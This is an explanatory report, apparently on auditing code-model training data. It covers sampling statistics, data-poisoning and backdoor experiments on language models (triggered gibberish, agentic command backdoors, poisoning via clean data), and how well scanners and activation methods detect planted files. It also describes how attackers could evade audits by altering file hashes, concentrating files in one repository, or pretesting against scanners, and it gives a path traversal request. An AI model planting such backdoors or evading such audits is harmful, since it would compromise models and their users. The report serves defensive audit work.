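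These calculations assume that investigation removes every false alarm. This is usually reasonable in disease surveys because someone investigates every positive test, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains. In a sample of 6.9 million code files, a false-positive rate of just 1% would leave about 69,000 false alarms to investigate. Investigation can also dismiss real cases, so APHIS, the animal health agency of the US Department of Agriculture, says that the sample size must allow for the recall of the whole testing procedure. If a scanner flags 60% of planted files and experts confirm 80% of those, overall recall is 48% and the auditor needs a sample of 14.5 million files.

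The rule of three is also easy to misuse when recall is low. Neither Bandit nor Semgrep reported missing authorization in any of the 1,355 files that Pourleyli and colleagues scanned. Without a correction for recall, the rule puts the upper bound at 0.22%, or about three files in 1,355, but the attacking agent then confirmed six cases. An auditor who knows the recall can divide the bound by it, so a recall of 60% raises a bound of 0.03% to 0.05%, but a clean scan sets no bound if recall is zero.

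Even a valid bound is a worst case, not the most likely value. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, suggests 2/(5*n*) as a better single estimate, which is 0.004% for 10,000 clean files. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using upper bounds in later calculations to be cautious can backfire, and recommends combining the data with what is already known.

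Sergeant's guide gives a formula for updating the probability of a claim of absence after a clean sample. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that somebody has planted 250 files among the 583 million. That chance should fall only to 9.96% after a clean sample of 10,000, and to about 0.6% after a clean sample of 6.9 million with perfect review. The 10% is invented, and an auditor would have little basis for choosing a starting figure, but a sample of 10,000 would barely change whatever figure the auditor chose.

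### Stratified samples

In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the corpus into groups and samples each separately. The obvious groups are the files the scanner flagged and the files it didn't. Experts judge a random sample from each group, and the auditor averages the two results, weighted by group size. The resulting estimate of prevalence can't be negative and doesn't require recall or false-positive figures from elsewhere.

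The saving in expert time can be small, though. With the scanner from the imaginary audit, where 31% of flagged files and 7% of unflagged ones were insecure, experts would have to judge about 3,000 files to estimate prevalence to within one percentage point, ideally about 650 flagged and 2,350 unflagged. Without any scanner, they would need 3,457. They would need about 45,000 if they used a random sample to measure the scanner's recall and false-positive rate and then applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, because recall is only 30 percentage points higher than the false-positive rate.

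An auditor can also stratify by programming language or source, because scanners' error rates vary between kinds of code and a single overall correction doesn't account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges this limitation for its 65,704 pairs of comments. Edwards and colleagues show how to apply the correction within each group, using error rates measured in that group. This requires enough expert-labelled files in every group, which is expensive in a corpus with hundreds of languages.

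An auditor who deliberately samples some sources out of proportion to their share of the corpus must reweight the results to match it. Liu and colleagues took 100 labelled skills from each of two marketplaces, although one supplied 64.4% of the full collection. They therefore weighted skills from the larger marketplace by 1.29 and those from the smaller one by 0.71. The weighting made little difference here, raising estimated recall from 82.5% to 83.8% and lowering estimated precision from 86.7% to 84.5%.

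Stratification can help much more in a search for rare files. Suppose 5% of a corpus of 583 million files comes from newly created accounts, and a file from such an account is 20 times as likely as any other to be planted. About 128 of 250 planted files would be in that 5%. An auditor who sampled only from those accounts would need about 670,000 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one planted file, a tenth of the number needed across the whole corpus. Vets do something similar when they test the farms most at risk. The gain depends on the factor of 20, which is invented for this example and which nobody has measured for planted code.

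### Duplicates and related files

Duplicate files complicate both kinds of claim, because the auditor has to decide whether to count distinct files or every occurrence. Either count is valid, but only the version of the corpus the developer used for training shows how often a file appeared in training.

Copies also help explain why scaling up from a sample of one commit in 128 gave Jahanshahi and Mockus too many files. A file that one commit replaced had a 0.8% chance of entering the sample, while a file that 50 commits replaced had a 32% chance. Multiplying by 128 counts each of them as 128 files, but the second should count as about three. Dividing each sampled file's count of one by its own chance of selection would correct this.

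Related files also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. In the full set, 845 sampled commits that named a CVE had changed 20,765 files. If each file were an independent draw, the relative standard error of that count would be about 0.7%. But all the files in a commit entered the sample together, so the standard error is at least 3.4%, and higher if a few commits changed very many files. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handled a similar problem by resampling whole papers, with all their comments, to calculate its intervals. A code auditor could resample whole repositories.

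Near-deduplication may reduce 250 similar planted files to one. An auditor who samples 6.9 million of 583 million files would then have a 1.2% chance of drawing the remaining copy, compared with a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the original 250. The attack would probably be weaker too, since the model would train on only one copy. An attacker who wants all 250 files to survive has to make them different enough to avoid deduplication, which could also make the rest harder to find after an auditor discovers one.

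### When someone chooses where the files go

According to Meletis and colleagues, surveys that claim an animal population is free from disease usually assume that the test is perfect and that every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested. They add that these assumptions usually don't hold. In a code corpus, an attacker can also break them on purpose.

A simple random sample offers some protection because every file is equally likely to be selected, wherever the attacker puts it. This works only if the attacker can't predict the sample. Jahanshahi and Mockus selected files by a hash of their content, which is effectively random for ordinary files and was fine for their purpose. But an attacker who knew the rule could calculate which planted files it would select, about two out of 250, and add a space or a comment to those until their hashes fell outside the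 sample. An auditor could prevent this by hashing each file's content together with a secret key.

Sampling whole repositories is riskier than sampling individual files. It lets reviewers see neighbouring files, but the attacker could put all 250 planted files in one repository. In that case, an auditor who reads everything in 1.2% of repositories has a 1.2% chance of finding any of them, compared with 95% if the auditor samples 1.2% of files individually.

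Risk-based sampling has a similar weakness. If the auditor looks only at new accounts, the audit can't detect an attacker who uses an old one. It also can't detect an attack in any other part of the corpus it leaves out, such as code without a description in the two large Python scans. An auditor could use part of the sample for suspicious groups and spread the rest over the whole corpus. This would keep some chance of detection everywhere but give up some of the saving.

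The attacker can also make the recall figure unreliable. The formula for the chance of detection assumes that the review catches or misses each planted file independently. Under that assumption, a scan of the whole corpus with a recall of only 1.2% would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 planted files. But files that one person planted for one purpose will probably use the same trick, and a scanner without a rule for it may miss all of them. If there is a 60% chance that the review recognises the trick at all, the chance of finding any of the files can't exceed 60%, even if the auditor checks every file in the corpus. The auditor can't estimate that 60% by testing the review on ordinary insecure code, because the attacker may have tested the planted files against the same scanner first.

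## Experiments with a few planted documents

The previous section's calculations assumed 250 planted files because in one large experiment that many were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That is a simple change in behavior, and no published experiment appears to have shown that so few documents in a training corpus can make a model write insecure code.

### How many documents it takes

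In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the text, and trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of planted documents.

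The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger phrase. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeable gibberish. With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the share were what mattered, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

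"Near-constant" is a fairly loose description, because nobody tested between 100 and 250 planted documents. The minimum could more than double from the smallest model to the largest without these results showing it. However, the effect appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, which suggests that the minimum doesn't vary that much.

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes the model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters, with planted samples making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Again, success depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had trained on. The same was true when they used fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on a smaller dataset, to try to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 made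 little difference.

### What the result leaves open

Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, describes the attacks in its summary as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model.

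Writing insecure code is more complex than producing gibberish, because the model has to write a plausible program with a particular flaw. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix and leave open whether complex behaviours require more planted documents.

The effect may also fade with further training on clean text. When the researchers continued training for at least 1,700 more steps, the model slowly became less likely to switch to German, although the effect didn't disappear. It faded at different speeds for three mixtures of planted and clean data that had all worked almost perfectly, and the researchers couldn't say why. In another appendix, they report that their attacks stopped working after post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. That test used small models and only one kind of post-training, so it is weak evidence about commercial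 models.

### Later experiments

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a planted effect can survive post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with planted documents making up 0.1% of the text. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted documents were meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger.

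Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt contained the command. With one type of trigger, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. The rate was 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest, so larger models were more vulnerable. With a second type of trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

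Ordinary tests didn't reveal any of this, because the planted documents didn't lower the models' scores on standard benchmarks and the models almost never produced the command without the trigger. Even with the trigger, success rates were low before post-training, because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format in which the tests presented it. An auditor who tested a model only at that stage could therefore miss the problem.

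The experiment used about 500,000 planted documents at the 0.1% rate, far more than the gibberish study. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500 for the largest model and the weaker trigger, the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the same run at the full rate. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that had reliably caused gibberish. This suggests that a more complex behaviour needs more planted text, but the comparison is rough because each reduced rate had only one training run and results vary a lot between runs. At the full rate, the run that reached 20.0% was one of three that averaged 10.5%.

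The attack by Hu and colleagues only required the model to reproduce a fixed command. They say it is still an open question whether planted documents can make a coding agent insert flaws suited to each project as durably.

Fine-tuning needs even fewer planted examples. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. With ten planted examples, 1% of the fine-tuning set, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. Model size made no consistent difference. These experiments give no reason to expect larger models to resist planted data better.

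Adding clean data does not always help, either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 planted examples meant to make it answer in German when a prompt mentioned the name Michael. The examples had no effect on their own. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none of the prompts without it.

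Clarke and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the model can't learn whether the unusual behaviour goes with the trigger or the task if every training example contains the trigger and the same kind of task. Clean examples of that task without the trigger would let the model learn that the behaviour goes with the trigger. The clean data has to resemble the planted data for this to work, and unrelated data weakened the effect. A minimum number of planted examples was also needed, however much clean data the researchers added.

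This is a problem for an audit that looks at files one at a time. None of the training examples contained any German, so a reviewer who read them all would have found nothing suspicious. An auditor who trained a test model only on the suspicious examples would also have seen no effect.

The share of bad data may still matter for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted text reduces a model's general quality instead of looking for a triggered behaviour. They compared the perplexity of models trained with and without corrupted text, testing both on the same clean text. The relative increase was approximately

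increase in perplexity = *C* × (corrupted share)ᵃ.

Under this formula, doubling the corrupted share multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ. Halder and colleagues found values of *a* that weren't whole numbers, whereas a simple smooth theory predicts that *a* equals 2. At that value, halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. Both *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so no single share is safe for every model. The study also can't show whether general quality depends on the share or the number of corrupted tokens, because doubling the share of a fixed amount of text also doubles the number.

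*Train in Vain* (2026) tested a way to stop others from training on a code dataset without permission. When altered code made up just 1% of the fine-tuning data, the code model StarCoderBase did only about as well as it had before fine-tuning.

### Can a scanner find planted insecure code?

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) is the most direct test of scanners on planted insecure code. The training set had 1,200 short Python samples, each with a description of what the code should do. Improta planted between 0 and 240 insecure samples, with no trigger, and ran Semgrep on the whole set each time.

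Semgrep flagged 91 samples even when nothing was planted. The last column in the table and the counts for 180 planted samples are calculated from the published figures.

| Planted | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – | – | 7.6% |
| 60 (5%) | 35 | 25 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 7.0% |
| 120 (10%) | 73 | 47 | 62 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 5.7% |
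| 180 (15%) | 110 | 70 | 52 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 5.1% |
| 240 (20%) | 149 | 91 | 38 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 4.0% |

Semgrep's recall hardly changed, but its precision rose from 0.30 to 0.80. Most of that rise comes from the larger share of insecure samples. The false-positive rate also fell by almost half, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 7.6%, precision would have risen from 0.29 to 0.67.

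The false-positive rate probably fell because the secure samples removed from the set were the ones Semgrep was more likely to flag wrongly. The total stayed at 1,200, so each insecure sample replaced a secure one. If the other samples stayed the same, Semgrep had wrongly flagged 53 of the 240 secure samples that were removed (22%), compared with 38 of the 960 that remained (4%). Semgrep seems more likely to flag code for tasks where a dangerous mistake is easy to make, even when the programmer has avoided the mistake. Its false-positive rate in a corpus will therefore depend on how much of the code performs such tasks.

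A recall of about 0.6 is higher than the 41% that Semgrep achieved on real Python CVEs. It may also be higher than an auditor could expect against a real attacker, because people can write harmful code that avoids known scanner rules (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*).

### Looking inside the model

Improta also tested two methods that look for planted samples in a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that the model computes when it processes a sample. Both assume that planted samples leave an unusual pattern in those numbers. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which the representations vary most and flags the samples that lie furthest along them. Activation clustering uses the numbers from the model's last hidden layer to sort the samples into two groups, one of which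 should contain the planted samples.

Improta fine-tuned three small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on the data and applied both methods to each. The table shows each method's best F1 score for finding planted samples. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are. All the best scores came from the sets with 240 planted samples.

| Method | Best F1 score | Wrongly flagged with nothing planted |
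|---|---:|---:|
| Semgrep | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0.40 | 1–61% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.34 | 10% |

Activation clustering had a slightly higher peak score but was much less stable. When nothing was planted, it wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of the samples, depending on the model and the clustering technique. One likely reason is that the method always splits the samples into two groups, even if all of them are clean.

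Spectral signatures was steadier, but its results depended heavily on the model. With 240 planted samples, half of the samples it flagged using CodeT5+ were planted. Using CodeBERT, only 3% were, which is worse than picking samples at random, since 20% of the set was planted.

The method's score was also limited by how many samples it flagged. The published figures for CodeT5+ imply that it flagged about 120 samples whether 60 or 240 were planted, so it couldn't have found more than half of the 240. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that the best settings for the method depend on the share of planted samples, which an auditor doesn't know.

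These methods would be even less useful on a large corpus. They need a model already trained on the data, and they then have to process every sample. Spectral signatures also needs enough planted samples to form a visible pattern. It already did poorly when 5% of the samples were planted, and 250 planted files in a corpus of 583 million would be a share more than 100,000 times smaller.

Improta tested only small models and short Python samples, and says the results may not apply to larger models or other attacks. Both methods were designed for attacks with a trigger, which gives the model something unusual to respond to, so they might do better against those.

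### Testing the trained model instead

An auditor can also test the finished model's behavior instead of examining its training data. Yan and colleagues built a tool that gives a code model many harmless, unfinished programs and looks for code structures that keep recurring in its answers. The tool then uses a language model to check whether those structures are insecure. In tests on 117 models, with four kinds of attack and three types of flaw, the tool was more than 97% accurate at detecting whether a model had been tampered with.

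The auditor has to specify the type of flaw in advance and provide suitable programs for the model to complete. The tool can therefore be used to test whether somebody has planted cross-site scripting flaws, for example, but a clean result is no evidence that other types are absent.

Small numbers of planted examples are also harder to detect this way. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audited fine-tuned models for behaviour planted on a particular task. The tasks were not limited to code. It identified the right task in 11 of 36 models with 10 planted examples, 22 of 36 with 30, and 23 of 36 with 50. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. The attack had probably hardly worked in some of the models it missed. When the researchers specified which task to check, the method detected 49 of the 53 models in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time.

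Neither approach reveals which files caused the behaviour. A developer who found a problem would still have to search the corpus before training a replacement.

### What a full scan would produce

Suppose someone has planted 250 insecure files among the 583 million in the full dataset that Jahanshahi and Mockus examined, and an auditor scans them all with Semgrep. Semgrep's false-positive rate on the clean samples was 7.6%, so the scan would produce about 44 million flags. Its recall was 0.58, so about 145 of those flags, or roughly one in 300,000, would be on planted files.

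If an expert needed one minute to judge each flag, reviewing them all would take about 740,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. A random sample of 10,000 flags would have only about a 3% chance of containing a planted file.

These figures rest on several assumptions. The false-positive rate and recall come from 1,200 short Python samples, whereas the corpus consists of whole files in many languages. The number 250 comes from models trained on general text that learned to produce gibberish, and an attack that plants insecure code might take more files. The calculation also counts every flag on an unplanted file as false, although some of those files would be insecure. Flagging them would be useful for other purposes but wouldn't help the auditor find the attacker's files.

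The false-positive rate is probably higher than it would be for most code, since the samples came largely from collections made for testing security. In the earlier scan of 4.4 million Python functions, only 1.0% had a Semgrep security flag. If 1.0% of files had one, the scan would produce about 5.8 million flags, and about one in 40,000 would be on a planted file. This is a large improvement, but there would still be far too many flags to review by hand.

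The developer could avoid the review by deleting every flagged file. At the original rates, this would remove 44 million files and leave about 105 planted ones. That is close to the 100 documents that failed to produce gibberish, so even a mediocre filter might defeat an attack that had barely enough files. But an attacker who had planted 600 files would still have about 250 left. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need near-perfect recall. This is right if an attacker can easily plant more files, but if planting is difficult, a filter that more than doubles the number required could be worthwhile.

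*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* found that a filter's recall is only weakly related to how well it protects the trained model. The number of planted files left behind may also explain this, since removing 90% of them does little good if the remaining 10% are enough for the attack. In the same study, the share of clean samples among those the filter keeps was a better guide to protection.

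To find the planted files without deleting millions of others, an auditor needs a far more specific test. For even half of the flagged files to be planted, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in four million, which probably requires an automatic way to confirm each hit.

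## Searches of very large code and web collections

A scan of an entire collection can work well if it has a narrow target and an automatic way to confirm each hit. Two searches published in 2025 had both. One found about 12,000 working passwords and keys in 400 terabytes of web data, and the other found 1,756 files on GitHub with the same exploitable flaw. GitHub had over 254 million public repositories, so a random sample of 10,000 would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of those files.

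### Credentials that still work

Programmers sometimes write a password or an API key (a code that identifies a program to an online service) directly into their source code, where anyone who reads the code can use it. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes how the company Truffle Security searched for such secrets in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that Leon says DeepSeek and other developers train on. Despite the title, the company had no access to DeepSeek's own training set.

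The archive held 2.67 billion pages in 90,000 files of about 4 gigabytes each. Truffle Security divided the files among 20 servers and scanned them with TruffleHog, its open-source scanner. TruffleHog looks for text that resembles a secret and then checks whether the matching service accepts it. The company configured the tool to report only secrets that passed this check.

The scan found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about 0.1% of the archive. That is an average of about 230 pages per secret, although 37% of the secrets appeared on only one page. A single key for Walk Score, a service that rates neighbourhoods, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. A random sample of 10,000 pages would have contained about ten with a working secret. This would be enough to estimate the rate roughly, but it would have revealed at most a handful of the secrets.

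False positives are unlikely when a login succeeds, so the hits needed no manual review. But a successful login only confirms that a secret worked on the day of the scan. Leon says that far more strings resembled secrets but could not be verified, and that a model can't distinguish valid keys from invalid ones during training, so both are equally bad examples. For an audit of training data, 11,908 is therefore a minimum number of hard-coded secrets, and the true number is probably much higher.

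This kind of scan can also be cheap. In *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets*, Marshall ran TruffleHog on every public repository on GitLab, a hosting service similar to GitHub, and found over 17,000 working secrets. The news site Techzine reports that the scan took just over 24 hours, with a thousand processes running at a time, and cost about $770. That is around 15 seconds of computing per repository and less than five cents per confirmed secret. An earlier scan of Bitbucket, another hosting service, found more than 6,200 secrets in 2.6 million repositories, according to TechRadar's *Security researcher uncovers 17,000 secrets in public GitLab repositories*. The rates were similar, at about 3.0 secrets per thousand repositories on GitLab and 2.4 on Bitbucket.

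### One flaw across GitHub

Akhoundali, Hamidi and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, searched GitHub for a path traversal flaw (CWE-22) in small web servers written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. A vulnerable server adds the requested path to the name of its public folder and sends back whatever file is there. Because `..` in a path means "go up one folder", a visitor who requests `../../etc/passwd` can read a file that the programmer never meant to publish.

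The oldest copy of this code that the researchers found dates from 2010. Commenters on that page warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted that the code was safe, one of them after testing it. The researchers think these commenters were misled because browsers and curl, a common command-line tool, usually remove the `..` parts before sending a request, but an attacker can use a tool that leaves them in.

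The search began with five keywords from the flawed code, including `http.createServer` and `path`. GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the researchers' program kept adding words from earlier results to split large queries into smaller ones. Semgrep then ran taint analysis on the files the search found. The program tried to start each flagged file in an isolated container, first on its own and then with its dependencies installed. The program placed a file of random text outside the server's folder and tried to retrieve it with a series of path traversal attacks. If the server returned the random text, the program counted the flaw as confirmed.

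| Stage | Files left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword search | 41,870 | – |
| Flagged by Semgrep | 8,397 | 20% |
| Started automatically | 4,489 | 53% |
| Exploited | 1,756 | 39% |

Without the final test, someone would have had to review 8,397 flags, and most of the flags on files that started would apparently have been false alarms. The test gave certainty but lowered recall, because it could not confirm vulnerabilities in files that failed to start. Akhoundali and colleagues manually ran the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start automatically, and 9 were vulnerable. At the same rate, about 1,170 of the 3,908 files that failed to start would be vulnerable, although popular projects may not be typical.

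Semgrep may have missed other vulnerable files. The researchers checked about 30 popular files that it had passed and found no flaws. Even if those files had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true flaw rate of almost 10%, or about 3,200 of the 33,436 files that Semgrep passed. The researchers also didn't investigate forks, which are copies of a project that other users make. The most popular vulnerable project had over 5,200 forks.

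The researchers sent full details and a proposed fix to 464 projects, and 63 (14%) fixed the flaw. Of 31 very popular projects that they contacted privately, 13 fixed it. They didn't notify most of the unpopular or abandoned projects. About 1,700 of the exploitable files therefore had no known fix, and developers may well include them in future training corpora. The history lookup that Jahanshahi and Mockus used on The Stack v2 would not detect these unrepaired files.

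Akhoundali and colleagues also tested whether chatbots reproduce the flaw. They used eight chatbots or chatbot settings and repeated each request ten times.

| Request | Exploitable answers |
|---|---:|
| Write a file server | 76 of 80 |
| Then make that server secure | 42 of 80 |
| Write a secure file server | 56 of 80 |

The researchers conclude that the chatbots learned the flaw from public code. This is plausible because copies had spread through tutorials and a Stack Overflow page with over 758,000 views. But they didn't trace any answer to its source, and the chatbots may have joined the two paths because that is the most obvious way to write such a server. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and others of a similar age, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

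### Why most flaws are harder to search for

Each search had an objective test for success, either a service accepting the key or a server returning the random text. Confirming most other flaws takes more than the file itself. To attack `find_invoices`, an auditor would need to run the shop's application with a working database. For `delete_invoice`, the auditor would also need to know who is allowed to delete an invoice, which the code doesn't specify.

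The path traversal flaw was unusually easy to confirm because all the faulty code is often in one file and uses only modules that come with Node.js. Many of the files could presumably run without the rest of their project, so the same search would probably work on individual files from a training corpus. Akhoundali and colleagues point out that other flaws would need their own keywords and attacks.

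An auditor could build a collection of these searches and run them all. Each would find specific insecure files and raise the confirmed minimum number of such files in the corpus, without the millions of false flags that a general Semgrep scan would produce. But the collection would cover only flaws that somebody had thought to include, so an attacker could evade it by planting a different one.

### What developers already remove

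Some developers search whole training corpora for malware and secrets. While preparing the data for StarCoder2 in late 2023, BigCode ran an antivirus scan on 654 million files and removed the 59,442 it flagged. According to Lozhkov and colleagues, BigCode added unofficial malware signatures from a group called SaneSecurity, but left out those with a high risk of false alarms.

That caution was necessary at this scale. With a false-positive rate of just 0.01%, the scan would have removed about 65,000 harmless files, which is more than it removed in total, so the actual rate must have been lower. This doesn't show how many of the removed files were malware or how much malware the signatures missed.

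BigCode redacted secrets more thoroughly from source code than from other text. In documentation, for example, it used StarPII to remove names, keys and email addresses but not passwords, so a working password in a tutorial could have stayed in the training data.

Later datasets have used similar methods. *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports that IBM scanned for malware with ClamAV and used StarPII to find secrets, which it replaced with placeholders, for its family of code models. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) presents a dataset of 67,453 agent skills that was scanned with TruffleHog before release. Its makers redacted 387 values that looked like secrets, and a final check found none that TruffleHog could verify as working. That check can't rule out types of secret that TruffleHog doesn't recognise.

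None of these steps removes code with ordinary flaws such as SQL injection. Removing such code would require a filter fast enough to run on every file and accurate enough to be useful.

### A cheap filter for biology text

The best-documented example of a filter that uses little compute comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to filter a corpus of about 410 million documents to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons. They first checked every document against a list of 6,178 technical terms and passed the 91.6% with fewer than two of these terms without further review. They then ran the rest through a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories.

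Preparing and running the filter took an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters. About half of that went into generating example documents to train the classifier, and less than a third into the filtering itself, which took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

In a test, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but its precision was only 44% to 58%, depending on the test set. The researchers could tolerate the false positives because they had plenty of other text. In one version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main corpus. The trained model knew less about the dangerous topics, but its average score on general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

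A developer of code models might also accept losing 8% of the files. But a word list is much less suited to finding insecure code, because insecure code has no vocabulary of its own. A version of `delete_invoice` with a permission check uses nearly the same words as the version without one. A list that caught 98% of SQL injection flaws would probably have to flag most code that uses a database. A word list could still be a useful first step for picking out files that handle passwords or database queries for a more intensive check.

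*DETER* (2026) describes a filter that removed 20% of a corpus's tokens to keep medical knowledge out of a model. One classifier selected both the text to remove and some of the text used to test the result, so the paper warns that the filter and the test may share blind spots. The same problem arises with code when one scanner is used both to filter a corpus and to grade the model trained on it.

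### The cost of having a model read every file

A language model could also read the whole corpus and look for flaws directly. Reading takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model and calculate how to adjust each parameter. For a model with *N* parameters and a corpus of *D* tokens,

cost of reading / cost of one training pass = 2*ND* / 6*ND* = 1/3.

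The fraction can be smaller in practice. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.3 operations per parameter per token in their training runs. The number was this high mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Reading the same text once would then take about a quarter as much computation as a training pass.

Developers also often train on the same text several times, but an auditor needs to read it only once. According to Lozhkov and colleagues, the largest StarCoder2 model has 15 billion parameters and was trained on 913 billion unique tokens. Training took about 3.87 × 10²³ operations, which corresponds to almost five passes through the data. A model of the same size would need 2.7 × 10²² operations to read the data once, about 7% of the training total.

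The table gives the estimated cost of several ways to read the corpus, as a share of the computing used to train that model.

| Reader | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Classifier with 0.4 billion parameters, all text | 0.2% |
| Model with 15 billion parameters, 5% of the text | 0.4% |
| Model with 15 billion parameters, all text | 7% |
| Model with 150 billion parameters, all text | 71% |
| Agent with 15 billion parameters, 150,000 tokens for each of 583 million files | 680% |

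The second row covers the case where a cheap scanner such as Semgrep flags about 5% of files and the model reads only those. The last row uses the roughly 150,000 tokens per file that Pourleyli and colleagues' two attacking agents needed. An average file in StarCoder2's training set has only about 1,300 tokens, so nearly all the cost comes from what the agents write and from rereading earlier steps. Storing intermediate results could reduce this cost considerably.

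A developer who can afford to train the model can therefore afford a single reading. Outside auditors, who have no training budget, would find it harder to pay for the computing. Having an agent attack every file would be too expensive for almost anyone, but an agent could attack a sample or the files that a cheaper method had picked out.

### How accurate AI auditors are

In one direct test, language models were not yet reliable enough to replace people in confirming flagged vulnerabilities. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) compared three automatic methods on 848 possible vulnerabilities in the code of agent skills. The first was a simple rule that dropped two harmless patterns. The other two gave a language model either the lines around the dangerous call or the whole function.

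| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple rule | 41.9% | 99.7% |
| Language model, nearby lines | 60.0% | 90.5% |
| Language model, whole function | 66.5% | 63.5% |

Showing the model more code raised its precision but made it reject over a third of the real flaws. The researchers judged none of the methods good enough and labelled every case by hand. An earlier step had selected these 848 cases, so real flaws were common among them. The same model would have lower precision on a whole corpus, where real flaws are presumably much rarer.

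AI agents that search for flaws themselves have had mixed results. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared agents built on open-source models with Bandit and found that every model raised many false alarms. Each model call took about 60 seconds per file on a local server, so one server would need about 1,100 years to go through 583 million files. Stronger models and better hardware would change both the number of false alarms and the speed.

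*Revelio* (2026), which introduces an agent for finding memory errors, is more encouraging. It reports that the agent had no false positives and higher recall than general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, at similar cost. But the researchers could not afford to run the agents on all 100 test projects, so they measured recall by directing each agent to the one file known to contain the vulnerability. Finding a flaw this way is easier than finding it in an entire project, and a corpus audit would have to cover hundreds of millions of files with no such hint.

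Several other studies give little or no information about false alarms, which matter most in a large scan:

- *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used 40 code changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities. It measured only recall, and its results come from single runs, although an agent can find different flaws each time.
- *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested models only on vulnerable functions. Precision was therefore 100% by definition, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have had a perfect score.
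- *CyberLLM* (2026) found that adding a language model to a set of fixed rules raised recall from 34% to about 70% on 47 known flaws, with no false alarms on clean files. However, the developers had made sure that the rules didn't flag those files, and had given the model instructions about common protective patterns.

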